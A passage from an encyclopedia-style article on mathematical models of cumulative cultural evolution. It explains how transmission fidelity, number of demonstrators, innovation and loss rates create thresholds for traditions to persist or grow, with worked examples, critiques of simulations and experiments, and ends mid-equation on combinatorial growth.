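# Transmission-fidelity threshold models of cumulative cultural evolution

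## What is cumulative culture, and what would it mean for it to have a threshold?

Cumulative culture is culture in which learners keep the changes that earlier people made and add their own. These changes usually bring some improvement, and they often build up to something no individual could have invented alone. According to the encyclopedia article *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026), the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to explain why human and animal repertoires differ so much. Most human technology is cumulative in this sense, including inventions popularly credited to one person. For example, Eli Whitney patented a cotton gin in 1794, but his machine built on a long line of Indian devices, called charkhi, that already separated a different type of cotton from its pods.

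Culture in a looser sense is common among animals. A cultural trait is behaviour or knowledge that individuals can acquire from others, such as a way of cracking nuts. In their review *Human cumulative culture*, Dean, Vale and colleagues (2013) report that observers at seven long-term chimpanzee sites judged 39 behaviour patterns to be cultural, including nut-cracking and a style of grooming with clasped hands. Other researchers have proposed 24 such traits for orangutans. Field experiments have shown that at least 20 species in the wild, including honeybees, learn from one another, and the true number is almost certainly much higher.

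These traditions mostly don't grow. A young rat comes to like a food after smelling it on another rat's fur, so two colonies in the same surroundings can end up with different diets. But *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) points out that this process never produces a skill that a single rat could not have learned by itself. Human traditions do produce such skills. The !Kung San of the Kalahari know how to find water in a desert and make arrow poison, and the Inuit, with the same kind of brain, know how to live on Arctic ice. Researchers disagree about how to define the difference. *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues* (Thornton and Mesoudi) rejects the view that cumulative culture is unique to humans, while Winters and Charbonneau (2025) hold that only humans can change their culture in an open-ended way. Still, no other species comes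 near the human case in scale.

Dean and colleagues reserve the term "cumulative culture" for changes, over many rounds of learning, that make a trait more complex or more efficient. They call it mere accumulation when a population gains traditions that don't build on one another, as when a troop of monkeys learns to eat ten new fruits. The distinction matters for the mathematical models because some of them track only whether a trait survives or how many traits a population has. Concluding from such a model that traits improve requires a further argument.

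### Learning alone and learning from others

If a girl tries to make a paper plane by folding sheets in different ways, throwing them and keeping whatever flies, she is using asocial learning, which means learning on her own by trial and error or reasoning. Social learning is learning influenced by other individuals, whether she watches them, hears them, receives instruction or examines what they have made. Forms of social learning differ in how much information passes from the demonstrator (the individual a learner copies) to the learner.

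The weakest form is local enhancement, which Galef (2006) defines in *Social Learning in Animals* as the ordinary activities of one individual drawing the attention of others to some part of the environment. The girl's older brother throws his planes from the top of the stairs and leaves spare paper there. She goes there, finds the paper, and starts folding. She has learned where to be and what to handle, but she works out how to fold the paper by herself.

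In emulation, the learner tries to reproduce a result. For example, a girl picks up one of her brother's finished paper planes and folds a new sheet into the same shape using whatever folds work. In imitation, she watches him make a plane and repeats his folds in order. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, describe emulation as copying the product and imitation as copying the process. Some authors use "imitation" more narrowly. Heyes (2024), in *Imitation*, uses it to mean copying a demonstrator's body movements. In teaching, the demonstrator also changes what he does. The brother slows down, unfolds a wing to show the hidden crease, and stops her when she makes a mistake, which he would not do if he were making a plane for himself.

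If the brother discovers that bending the back of the wings slightly upward stops the plane from diving, local enhancement will not pass this improvement on. His sister has to discover folding for herself, and she would have to discover the bend for herself too. Boyd and Richerson make this argument about early humans striking flakes from stones. Companions who spent time near a toolmaker, and so near the right stones, might each learn to strike flakes, but if one especially talented individual found a better way, the improvement would not spread.

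Emulation may be enough to pass on the bend, which is visible on the finished plane, but less reliable for a crease hidden inside the fuselage. Imitation and teaching can transmit both. Derex notes a similar pattern in experiments with people, where emulation has supported improvement when the tool is simple and its design shows how to make it.

Most of the models replace these mechanisms with a single quantity, transmission fidelity, which is how reliably or accurately a trait passes from demonstrator to learner. In the simplest models, it is the probability that one attempt at learning succeeds. This keeps the models simple and lets researchers calculate the fidelity a tradition needs, but not determine whether emulation, imitation or teaching provides it.

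### The ratchet

A mechanical ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. Tomasello used it as a metaphor for human culture in 1994. He argued that accurate social learning keeps a trait from disappearing or decaying between generations, giving people a chance to modify it. Accurate learning then preserves the modified version, which the next modification builds on. In the paper-plane case, the girl learns her brother's bend and adds a weight to the nose, and whoever learns from her starts with both.

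The ratchet works only if someone invents improvements and learners retain them. Tomasello argued that humans differ from other animals mainly in how well they retain improvements. Language, teaching and efficient imitation let humans pass on knowledge with higher fidelity than other species do. Observations of other primates give this view some support, because these animals invent useful new behaviours fairly often but the inventions very rarely spread.

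The metaphor does not explain, though, why accurate copying should lead to improvement rather than repetition. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, proposed that accurate copying allows improvement by making traits last longer. People can refine a trait only while it exists, so a trait that lasts longer has more opportunities to improve.

If a trait lasts ten times longer, it can be roughly a thousand times more likely to become complex through successive refinements. Suppose that a useful refinement turns up at random about once in fifty generations. A trait that lasts ten generations on average has a 1 in 6 chance of being refined before it vanishes, while one that lasts a hundred generations has a 2 in 3 chance. If each new version is as durable as the old one, the chance of five refinements in a row is about 1 in 7,800 for the short-lived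 trait and about 1 in 8 for the long-lived one.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

That calculation shows a small cause having a large effect, but it contains no threshold in any strict sense. Writers on cultural evolution use "threshold" for at least three different things, which have different consequences.

In the strictest sense, a threshold is a change of regime, a parameter value at which the long-run outcome changes in kind. Enquist and colleagues model a very large population where each learner makes one attempt to learn from each of several randomly chosen demonstrators. A trait can persist there only if the fidelity multiplied by the number of demonstrators is greater than 1. With two demonstrators, the threshold is a fidelity of 0.5. At 0.45 the trait dies out, and at 0.55 it settles in about a third of the population. The trait's long-run frequency rises gradually above the threshold,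 and at 0.51 it is only about 8%. When there is a change of regime, whether a difference in fidelity crosses the threshold matters more than how large it is. The trait still dies out if fidelity rises from 0.2 to 0.45, but the much smaller rise from 0.45 to 0.55 allows it to persist.

A steep but smooth response differs from a sharp threshold. In a single line of people, each of whom can copy only the person before, a trait copied successfully with probability 0.90 reaches ten people on average, counting its inventor. With probability 0.99 it reaches a hundred, but the average rises smoothly between those values, with no change in kind. Real populations behave more like this than like the idealised case, because chance eventually eliminates every trait in a finite population. The sharp line between extinction and persistence becomes a steep curve, on which a small rise in fidelity takes traits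 "from being short lived to virtually immortal", as Enquist and colleagues put it. They call this a threshold effect as well. The distinction makes little practical difference for a trait that would last thousands of generations, but it matters in small groups, where the curve is gentler and a slight gain in fidelity extends a trait's life by less.

The word can also refer to a feedback loop, in which gains raise the rate of later gains. Suppose two communities start with ten traits each, and one adds a single trait per generation while the other adds a tenth of what it already has. After a hundred generations, the first has 110 traits and the second has about 138,000. Historical counts of books and notable contributions in fields from chemistry to symphonic music look more like the second case, although the counts involve some subjective judgement. *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*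 (Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2008) attributes such growth to creativity that increases as culture does.

Feedback can make growth look abrupt even when no parameter crosses a critical value. *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020) models items that combine to produce new ones and sometimes go extinct. The number of items barely grows for a long time and then explodes. The two parameters of the simplest version stay fixed, so the threshold is a moment in time. A sudden burst of invention in the historical or archaeological record is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that people's abilities changed at that date.

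A model can have a change of regime without runaway growth. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated groups that gain and lose traits, and varied the loss rate, which is how often traits disappear relative to how often new ones appear. The simulated cultures became far richer when the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. But at 0.4, the number of traits could either grow exponentially or level off, depending on which kinds of innovation were most frequent.

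### The parameters that recur

Three parameters recur in this literature: transmission fidelity, innovation rate and population size. The innovation rate is how often new traits or new versions of old ones appear. Lewis and Laland divide it into inventing from scratch, modifying one existing trait and combining two. Population size here means the number of individuals who can learn from one another. Larger populations produce more variation, offer each learner more demonstrators and lose traits less easily. They can also hold more knowledge than any one member does. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew them all.

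These parameters can partly compensate for one another. If fidelity times the number of demonstrators must exceed 1, a learner with two demonstrators needs a fidelity above 0.5, while a learner with four needs a fidelity above only 0.25. A species might therefore cross the threshold because its members became more sociable, without copying any better. Researchers have nonetheless tended to study one factor at a time, which *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* (2016) criticises.

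According to Charbonneau (2021), many cultural evolutionists credit human success to accurate transmission "rather than brute intelligence". If they are right about a threshold, a modest cognitive difference between early humans and other apes could explain an enormous difference in power. The question matters for AI because developers can copy a trained system exactly and run thousands of copies on new problems, which changes fidelity, population size and perhaps the innovation rate at once.

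## How accurately must learners copy for a tradition to survive?

When each learner has only one demonstrator, a tradition survives only if copying is perfect. Enquist and colleagues derive this from a very simple model in which a person either has a trait or lacks it, nobody is born with it, and each generation learns from the previous one and is then replaced by the next.

A simple model starts with a large village in which every adult can tie a certain knot. Each child watches one randomly chosen adult. If that adult can tie the knot, the child learns it with probability p, the transmission fidelity. Otherwise the child never learns it. When a share x of the adults can tie the knot, a share px of the children learn it, so after t generations the share has fallen from x₀ to x₀pᵗ. At a fidelity of 0.9, the share falls from 100% to 90% after one generation, 81% after two, and 12% after twenty.

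Repeated attempts slow the decline but don't stop it. A child who makes n attempts with the same adult succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still below 1. With four attempts at a fidelity of 0.5, the probability is 94%, and after twenty generations only 28% of the village can tie the knot. The result is the same whether the one adult a child learns from is a parent or a stranger.

This is a problem for some accounts of animal traditions, because researchers often suppose that young primates and dolphins learn skills from their mothers. Enquist and colleagues cite an analysis of the primate literature in which 33 of 46 reports of young animals learning from adults involved infants and their mothers. If the mother is the only demonstrator, something else must be sustaining those traditions.

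### Why a second demonstrator changes the outcome

Now let the child make the same four attempts, at the same fidelity of 0.5, but with four different adults. An attempt succeeds only if the adult has the trait and the learning works, so it fails with probability 1 − px. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − px)ⁿ, and the share of the next generation with the trait is

x′ = 1 − (1 − px)ⁿ.

In the first generation, it makes no difference whether children make all four attempts with one adult or one attempt with each of four adults. Every adult can tie the knot, and 94% of the children learn it either way. In the second generation, 88% of children who stick with one adult learn it, compared with 92% of those who go to four, because a child loses all four attempts if their only teacher can't tie the knot, but just one attempt if one of four teachers can't. Over later generations, the share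 who learn the knot keeps falling towards zero when children stick with one adult, but settles at about 91% when they go to four.

A tradition survives only if copying fidelity, p, times the number of demonstrators each child watches, n, exceeds 1. The reason is easiest to see when the trait is rare. If one adult in a village has just invented a knot and each child watches n adults, then on average n children watch the inventor and pn of them learn the knot. After the inventor dies, more people know the knot than before if pn is greater than 1, and fewer do if it is less than 1. An infection likewise spreads only if each case causes more than one new case. As the knot becomes common, more of the successful lessons go to children who have already learned it from somebody else, much as an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. The share of people who know the knot stops growing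 when the gains no longer exceed the losses. With a single demonstrator, pn equals p, so the tradition always dies out if copying is imperfect.

For two demonstrators the long-run share has a simple formula. Setting x′ equal to x and solving gives

x = (2p − 1)/p²

whenever p is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. The share starts from zero at the threshold and reaches 56% at a fidelity of 0.6 and 94% at 0.8. It climbs fastest at the start, by about eight percentage points for the first extra point of fidelity, compared with about a quarter of a point when fidelity is already 0.9.

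Extinction is slow just below the threshold. If everyone starts with the trait and fidelity is 0.49, 23% of people still have it after ten generations, and that share takes about a hundred generations, or some 2,500 years for humans, to fall to 1%. A tradition that has lasted for centuries may therefore still be disappearing.

It also takes much more fidelity to make a trait nearly universal than to keep it in existence:

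| Demonstrators per learner | Fidelity needed for the trait to persist | Fidelity needed for 90% of people to have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only perfect copying | only perfect copying |
| 2 | above 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 4 | above 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 10 | above 0.10 | 0.23 |

The low thresholds in the lower rows depend on the model giving a learner with ten demonstrators ten full attempts. If the learner instead has a fixed amount of time to divide, each demonstrator gets less of it and each attempt is less likely to work. Suppose two half-length lessons from one adult would teach as much as one full-length lesson. Then, with two demonstrators, a trait survives if a learner who spent all the time with one competent adult would have more than a 75% chance of learning it. With very many demonstrators, that threshold falls only to 63%, so most of the benefit comes from the second demonstrator.

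Simulations by Enquist and colleagues support this. They gave each learner ten attempts at a fidelity of 0.2, spread over a varying number of demonstrators, and the largest improvement came from adding a second demonstrator. The equation shows why. Ten attempts with one adult who has the trait succeed 89% of the time, but the trait still decays. Five attempts with each of two adults, such as parents, maintain it in about 76% of the population, almost as much as the roughly 84% maintained by one attempt with each of ten adults.

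### Can anything rescue a single demonstrator?

Enquist and colleagues tested two ways in which a trait might survive with one demonstrator per learner. First, a useful trait could make up for failed lessons by helping people live longer and so demonstrate it for longer. At a fidelity of 0.9, people with the trait must survive more than 11% longer than others for it to persist, and 111% longer to keep it in 90% of the population. Natural selection rarely produces differences of that size.

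The second is rediscovery. Suppose that anyone who fails to learn from others finds the trait alone with probability a. The long-run share is then a/(1 − p(1 − a)). Keeping the trait at 90% with a fidelity of p = 0.9 requires a to be 0.474. About 47% of people would then have the trait even if nobody learned from others, so social learning adds to a habit that was already common. For a trait that only 1% of people would discover on their own, the same fidelity produces a long-run share of 9%, which is nine times higher but still far too low for a custom.

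Rediscovery also fails to make a group settle on one method. If there are six equally good ways to open a nut and individuals keep rediscovering them on their own, all six stay in use. When learners copy from several demonstrators, one method can spread by chance until most of the group shares it. So if nearly everybody in a population uses the same arbitrary method, that is some evidence that learners have more than one demonstrator, though a method could also take over because it is easier or more rewarding than the others.

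The seriousness of the problem depends on how accurately learners copy in practice, and the evidence for that is weaker than the algebra. Enquist and colleagues argue that fidelities as high as 0.9 are rare in humans and rarer in other animals. For humans, they rely on correlations between demonstrators and learners, which do not measure the chance that a willing learner succeeds. Birdsong, one of the most accurate cases known in animals, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation, even though many young birds hear several tutors. Enquist and colleagues concede, however, that an apprentice who trains for years may copy almost perfectly. In the model, a trait with a fidelity of 0.999 and one demonstrator per learner eventually disappears, but it takes nearly 700 generations to halve in frequency, and most crafts become obsolete much sooner.

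Some traditions that appear to come from one parent have other sources. Young marsh tits seem to learn their song from their fathers, but their mothers sing an almost identical song while the young are copying. In one survey of the Maya, sons learned hunting skills from their fathers in 64% of cases, from other relatives in 13% and from unrelated people in 23%. These figures don't show whether any one boy learned from several people, which matters because a village where each boy has only one teacher loses the skill, whoever the teachers are.

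*Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture* (Claidière and Sperber, 2009) uses a different formal model and also concludes that animal imitation isn't faithful enough to keep traditions stable. Imitation may still explain how a new behaviour spreads.

### Chance in small groups

The threshold of pn = 1 leaves out luck, which matters most when a trait is new. With two demonstrators per learner and a fidelity of 0.6, an inventor passes the trait to 1.2 learners on average, which is enough for growth. But the number is often zero, so a trait that starts with one person has only about a 31% chance of becoming established. At a fidelity of 0.9, the chance is about 73%.

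The model by Enquist and colleagues predicts that many good inventions will vanish early by chance. This could explain why useful inventions by monkeys and apes so seldom spread in the wild, which has puzzled researchers. Some primatologists attribute the different habits of neighbouring chimpanzee groups in similar surroundings to a tendency to conform, but Enquist and colleagues conclude that the groups could differ simply because different inventions happened to survive in each.

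An established trait is far safer. At a fidelity of 0.6 with two demonstrators, 56% of people have it, and it vanishes in a single generation only if every learner fails to copy it. The odds of that are about 1 in 3,300 in a group of ten and around 1 in 10³⁵ in a group of a hundred. A run of bad generations is more likely to cause extinction than a single disaster, but it also rapidly becomes less likely as the group grows. When Enquist and colleagues compared groups of 30, 50 and 100, a gain in fidelity lengthened a trait's life most in the largest group. Each addition to the group multiplies the trait's expected life when fidelity is above the threshold, but extends it only a little when fidelity is below.

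### Experiments with one demonstrator and several

The experiment that most closely matches the model is Eriksson and Coultas's *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*. It compared two kinds of transmission chain, in which participants learn from the output of those before them. In one kind, each participant received the same story twice from one person, and in the other, once from each of two people, whose versions could differ. Everyone received the story twice, so only the number of sources varied. Two sources had an advantage over one.

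In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) used harder skills and a larger contrast, giving learners access to either one demonstrator or five from the previous laboratory generation. In the first experiment, beginners had to work out how to use an image-editing program. Over ten generations, those with five demonstrators became steadily more skilful, while those with one did not improve. In the second, the researchers trained the first generation as experts in tying knots. The skill then decayed faster with one demonstrator than with five. In the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five demonstrators outperformed every participant with one.

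The difference between the groups is striking, but its cause is less clear. Wilks (2022) notes that extra demonstrators could help by letting learners either pool information from several people or simply pick the best one. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, point out that Muthukrishna and colleagues told participants how well each demonstrator had scored. Participants tended to copy the top scorer in the image-editing task and overwhelmingly chose to watch one person in the knot task. The results may therefore reflect choosing one demonstrator more than combining information from several. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a 2022 review, each generation also had only one learner in the one-demonstrator chains but five in the others, so more people were trying things out.

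In the model, picking a successful person is usually a poor substitute for sampling widely. With ten attempts at a fidelity of 0.5, a learner should use at least one on someone chosen at random, rather than all ten on one successful person, unless having the trait makes success more than 512 times as likely. But this calculation concerns whether a learner gets the trait at all, whereas participants in the knot experiment could see who tied knots well and had to learn a good version.

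Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, got a different result with paper planes. They asked people to build planes that would fly as far as possible after seeing those of one, two or three predecessors. Contrary to their expectations, larger groups had no advantage. However, participants with more planes to study had less time for each, and in the model a fixed budget of this kind weakens the benefit of extra demonstrators.

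Fay and colleagues removed that problem by keeping the average viewing time per plane constant. They recruited 543 students and had each learner inspect one, two or four planes, without the option of skipping bad ones. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres with one demonstrator. The changes with two demonstrators (a rise of 0.22 metres) and four (a fall of 0.23 metres) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Students who each built eight planes alone improved by 1.38 metres. The larger groups improved less than those with one demonstrator, even though they started with more varied planes and their best planes flew further.

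Fay and colleagues argue that several planes overload working memory and make copying less accurate. They had raters score how similar planes from successive generations looked, and similarity fell as the number of demonstrators rose. This is weak support because a student who reproduced one of four planes perfectly would still score low against the other three, and a student who combined features of all four would not closely match any of them. They acknowledge that recombination may have contributed.

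These results do not contradict the condition that pn must exceed 1. Most students can fold some kind of paper plane without help, so the trait was never at risk of being lost, and the experiment measured its quality. The study does, however, cast doubt on the assumption that p stays the same as n grows. If a second demonstrator distracts the learner enough to cut fidelity from 0.8 to 0.45, pn rises only from 0.8 to 0.9 and the trait is still lost.

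### When demonstrators share the same errors

Pooling works because one demonstrator can supply what another lacks, so the gaps in their knowledge must be at least partly independent. Two parents who learned a skill from the same teacher may both have it or both lack it. At a fidelity of 0.6, a trait survives if every learner has two independent demonstrators, but dies out if more than about 56% of learners have a pair whose knowledge matches in this way.

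Copying can also fail because of the learner. Suppose that 40% of children cannot follow a particular knot, whoever ties it for them. The average fidelity is still 0.6, and the knot still persists with two demonstrators, but in 33% of the population instead of 56%. Adding demonstrators cannot raise that figure above 60%, whereas ten demonstrators would bring it close to 100% if the failures were independent.

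Shared mistakes are harder for learners to avoid, because agreement among demonstrators makes the mistakes look correct. Suppose each of five demonstrators has an 80% chance of performing a step correctly, and a learner copies the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the learner gets the step right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistake at the same time, the figure stays at 80%, and a learner who gets the step wrong has seen all five demonstrators agree.

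An experiment with knots shows how such agreement can arise. In *Unknotting the interactive effects of learning processes on cultural evolutionary dynamics*, 101 people at Durham University watched a video of someone tying a reef knot or a granny knot and were asked to copy it. Their errors were systematic, reflecting mirroring, handedness and a tendency to repeat a movement. A reef knot consists of two half-knots tied in opposite directions, so a learner who repeats the first half produces a granny knot. If many learners make this error, most of the next generation's demonstrators will tie granny knots, and consulting more of them will not recover the reef knot.

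## Can a small drop in the loss of traits start runaway accumulation?

Whether a repertoire of traits keeps growing depends on how often new traits appear and old ones vanish. Lewis and Laland explored this by simulation, adapting a framework that Enquist, Ghirlanda and Eriksson published in 2011. The framework lists the traits present in a population but does not record who knows them, so it contains no learners or demonstrators.

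The simulation starts by drawing two "seed traits" at random from ten that people could invent from scratch. Suppose the ten include using a stick and using a sharp flake of stone. One of four events then happens:

- With probability r₁, the population invents another seed trait (novel invention).
- With probability r₂, it joins two traits into a third, such as a spear made from a stick and a flake (combination).
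- With probability r₃, it produces a new version of a trait, such as a longer spear (modification).
- With probability r₄, it loses a trait.

The four probabilities sum to 1, and the simulation repeats this step 5,000 times. New traits join the list without replacing old ones, so a population that invents the spear still has the stick. Two traits cannot combine if they share a seed, so no trait can contain more than ten seeds, though it can collect any number of modifications. Lewis and Laland measured a trait's complexity by adding its seeds and modifications, so the longer spear scores 3.

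Each trait also has a utility, a number for how useful it is. Seeds start with a utility between 0.75 and 1. A modified trait gets the utility of the original plus a small random amount, which can be negative, and a combination gets the utility of its better component plus a similar random amount. When a loss occurs, less useful traits are more likely to disappear. A trait with a utility of 0.5 is twice as likely to disappear as one with a utility of 1. This rule represents people's tendency to copy those who do well. Because every loss removes one trait, utility affects how good the culture becomes but not whether the number of traits grows.

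Lewis and Laland tried loss rates from 0.2 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. For each loss rate, they tried every split of the remaining probability in the same steps, with no rate set to zero. They simulated ten populations for each of the 56 resulting settings, then combined measures such as the number of traits, their complexity and their utility into one score for how cumulative each culture was.

When the loss rate was above 0.5, populations had few traits and sometimes none. Some accumulation occurred at 0.5, accumulation jumped sharply at 0.4, and at lower rates almost every population built up a rich culture. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75% of the variance in the score, the combination rate 30%, and the modification rate 10%. These percentages total more than 100 because the rates are not independent. Novel invention had no significant effect. Lewis and Laland concluded that modest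 increases in transmission fidelity can lead to cumulative culture.

### Why the threshold is near 0.5

Suppose that every creative event adds one trait. The list then grows by one with probability 1 − r₄ and shrinks by one with probability r₄, so the expected change per event is

(1 − r₄) − r₄ = 1 − 2r₄.

The average change in the number of traits per event is positive when the loss rate is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. The length of the list follows a random walk, going up or down at each event as if on the toss of a weighted coin. At a loss rate of 0.4, a population should gain about 1,000 traits over 5,000 events. At 0.6, the list shrinks until it stays at about two traits or fewer. The calculation uses no facts about culture, so it applies to any list that gains and loses items in this way.

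The published graphs show that this is not quite right. Lewis and Laland plotted two settings with a loss rate of 0.4, both of which should have ended with around 1,000 traits. In one, where novel invention had a probability of only 0.1, the number of traits climbed into the hundreds. In the other, where it had a probability of 0.3, the number levelled off below 80. The likely reason is the limit of ten seeds. Once a population has all ten, novel invention adds nothing until one of them disappears, so the list can keep growing only if combination and modification together outpace loss:

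r₂ + r₃ > r₄.

In the first setting, combination and modification add up to 0.5, which is more than 0.4. In the second they add up to 0.3, which is less. Applying this condition to all 56 settings gives the following:

| Loss rate | Expected change per event if every creative event adds a trait | Settings simulated | Settings where combination and modification outpace loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6 | 21 | 20 |
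| 0.3 | +0.4 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

This fits the reported results well. No settings allow sustained growth at a loss rate of 0.5, but some do at 0.4 and nearly all do at 0.2.

The same bookkeeping also explains most of the ranking of the four rates. If each setting is scored as r₂ + r₃ − r₄, without running the simulation, the loss rate explains 76% of the variance, combination and modification 27% each, and novel invention 3%. Loss ranks first because the rates must sum to 1, so a higher loss rate also leaves less room for combination and modification. The bookkeeping does not explain why combination mattered more than modification in the simulation. A plausible reason is that a combination adds the complexity of two traits, whereas a modification adds only one step.

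The result for novel invention also follows partly from the model's design, because a population soon runs out of seeds. Lewis and Laland report similar results with twenty seeds, but 5,000 events are enough to exhaust those too. They acknowledge that no one in their model can invent a complex trait from scratch, so it could not have shown such inventors to be important.

Lewis and Laland anticipated the objection that a lower loss rate automatically means more creativity, so they ran a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently. The four strongest effects on the score were the loss rate or interactions between it and other rates. The random walk should produce such interactions, because extra combination and modification achieve little if losses cancel them out. But when the rates are independent, 0.5 is no longer a fixed threshold. Growth begins wherever gains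 outpace losses, which a population can achieve by becoming more creative as well as by losing less.

One of the rankings also reversed in the second set, where modification had a larger effect than combination. That weakens the paper's claim that progress depends more on combining traits than on refining them.

### From fidelity to loss

In their main simulation, Lewis and Laland used the loss rate of traits as a proxy for transmission fidelity. They relied on Enquist and colleagues' finding that trait lifetime rises steeply with fidelity. In Enquist and colleagues' simulations, lifetimes ranged from about ten to a thousand generations at fidelities between 0.4 and 0.65.

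The loss rate is the share of all changes that are losses, so it depends on how often traits are gained as well as how long they last. Suppose that people add one new trait per generation, however many they already have. If traits last 100 generations on average, the repertoire levels off at about 100 traits, when one trait is also lost per generation. If traits last 200 generations, it levels off at about 200. In both cases, losses end up as half of all changes, so better copying makes the culture larger without starting runaway growth.

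The loss rate can stay below 0.5 only if gains keep pace with the size of the repertoire. Suppose each existing trait gives rise to a new one every 50 generations on average. If traits last 45 generations, each produces fewer than one new trait on average and the repertoire shrinks, with losses making up 53% of changes. If they last 55 generations, each produces more than one and the repertoire grows, with losses making up 48%. Because trait lifetime rises steeply with fidelity, a small improvement in copying could turn a shrinking repertoire into a growing one.

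This is the strongest case that can be made for Lewis and Laland's conclusion, but it has two limits. A small drop in the loss of traits starts runaway accumulation only in a population already close to the threshold, and the simulation doesn't show how close any species was. Growth just beyond the threshold is also slow. The repertoire takes about 380 generations to double when traits last 55 generations, or some 9,500 years for humans, and about 70 generations when traits last 100.

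Exponential growth also depends on the assumption that events become more frequent as traits accumulate. The simulation counts events, and a repertoire that gains 0.1 traits per event grows linearly. To get exponential curves, Lewis and Laland set the number of events per unit of time to a quarter of the number of traits, which turns the same gain into growth of 2.5% per unit of time. They reasoned that a larger repertoire has more traits to lose and more material for new ones. This is sensible if inventors lack ideas, but if they mainly lack time, growth could stay linear even with very few losses.

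Derex cites the paper for the long-standing view that high-fidelity transmission is essential to cumulative culture. The simulation supports the weaker claim that a repertoire can keep growing only if it gains traits faster than it loses them, and that accurate copying is one way to achieve this.

When modification was frequent and loss was rare, however, the simulated populations kept many poor versions of their traits and never settled on a best one. Lewis and Laland suggest that this may help explain why harmful customs persist in human societies. But having several versions of a trait also protected its lineage, since losing one version left the others in place.

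### Adding individuals and prerequisites

In Lewis and Laland's model, a trait with fifty modifications is no harder to keep than one with none. A composite trait also survives when its components disappear, so a population could lose flakes and still have the spears made from them. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* criticises population-level models for ignoring this kind of dependence. For example, people could invent algebra only once they had a number system.

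Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi, in *From cultural traditions to cumulative culture*, simulated individuals who learn a trait level by level. A learner who fails at one level cannot go on to the next with that demonstrator. At a fidelity of 0.8, a beginner has a 33% chance of learning five levels from one expert, but only about a 1% chance of learning twenty. The average level in the population therefore rises at first and then stabilises. Raising the innovation rate tenfold adds only about three levels, which agrees with Lewis and Laland's conclusion that innovation matters less than retention.

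Kempe and colleagues also found two regimes. A population has a few simple traits if fidelity times the number of demonstrators is below 1, and can have many complex ones if it is above 1. The same condition determines whether a single trait survives. Even a group of 30 people with two demonstrators each and a fidelity of 0.65 can maintain about 300 traits. Crossing this threshold does not start runaway accumulation, however, because complexity stops rising once learners can no longer absorb everything their demonstrators know. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which also models brain evolution, has a fidelity threshold too, but a much higher one, about 0.85 even when social learning is already widespread.

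Madsen and Lipo (2014), in *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, added prerequisites to a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In Axelrod's model, simulated people on a grid copy their neighbours, most often those who already resemble them. Madsen and Lipo arranged traits in trees, where each trait requires the ones above it, as long division requires subtraction. A learner who lacks a prerequisite cannot copy the trait, but the neighbour may teach the most basic missing prerequisite instead. The researchers varied the probability of such teaching from 0.05 to 0.9.

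There were two regimes here too. When teaching was rare, people's knowledge hardly deepened. When it was more common, knowledge reached about three-quarters of the maximum depth, and raising the probability of teaching beyond about 0.4 made no difference. Populations of 100, 225 and 400 gave much the same results. Some innovation was necessary, since without it every population converged on a single shared culture, but doubling the innovation rate had little effect.

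The resemblance to Lewis and Laland's 0.4 is a coincidence, because one number is a probability of teaching and the other is a share of events. Runaway growth was also impossible, because the trees had a fixed size and were only three or five levels deep. Part of the effect of teaching follows from the rules. In the published algorithm, a learner who copies a trait normally gives up one that the neighbour lacks, while a learner who is taught a prerequisite gives up nothing. Teaching was therefore one of the few ways anyone could gain knowledge without losing some.

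In *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?*, Winters (2020) presents a model with the opposite result. In it, 100 simulated individuals try to match strings of letters representing problems with strings representing solutions, then move on to longer problems. Winters varied the chance that a newcomer inherits none of the previous generation's solutions. When individuals could only make small changes to existing solutions, complexity grew steadily with perfect inheritance and stalled when half of the newcomers inherited nothing. When they could also combine solutions, complexity grew most when half inherited nothing. Winters concludes that low information loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving harder problems, because forgetting frees people from inherited solutions that block better ones.

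This shows that losing solutions can help a population search, but it is weaker evidence against a fidelity threshold than it seems. Winters measures complexity by the length of the longest problem, and every newcomer in the model inherits the current problem perfectly, with or without any solutions. The quantity that keeps growing is therefore never lost in transmission.

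## Does combining existing traits make technology grow faster and faster?

In principle, combining existing traits makes technology grow faster and faster, because the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of traits. A population with n traits can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 traits make 45 pairs and 100 traits make 4,950. Lewis and Laland's simulated cultures grew richer when combination was frequent, but the rate of combination was fixed regardless of the number of traits. If instead 1% of all pairs yielded a new trait in each generation, a population with 10 traits would gain about one trait every two generations, while a population with 100 traits would gain about 50 per generation.

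Starting from 10 traits, such a population has about 18 after ten generations, 69 after twenty, 1,600 after twenty-five and a million after twenty-seven. This is faster than exponential growth, which adds the same percentage every generation. Here the percentage rises with the number of traits, from 4.5% with 10 traits to about 50% with 100.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, write the continuous version as dN/dt = μN², where N is the number of inventions and μ measures how readily pairs combine. Its solution is

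N = N₀/(1 − μN₀t),

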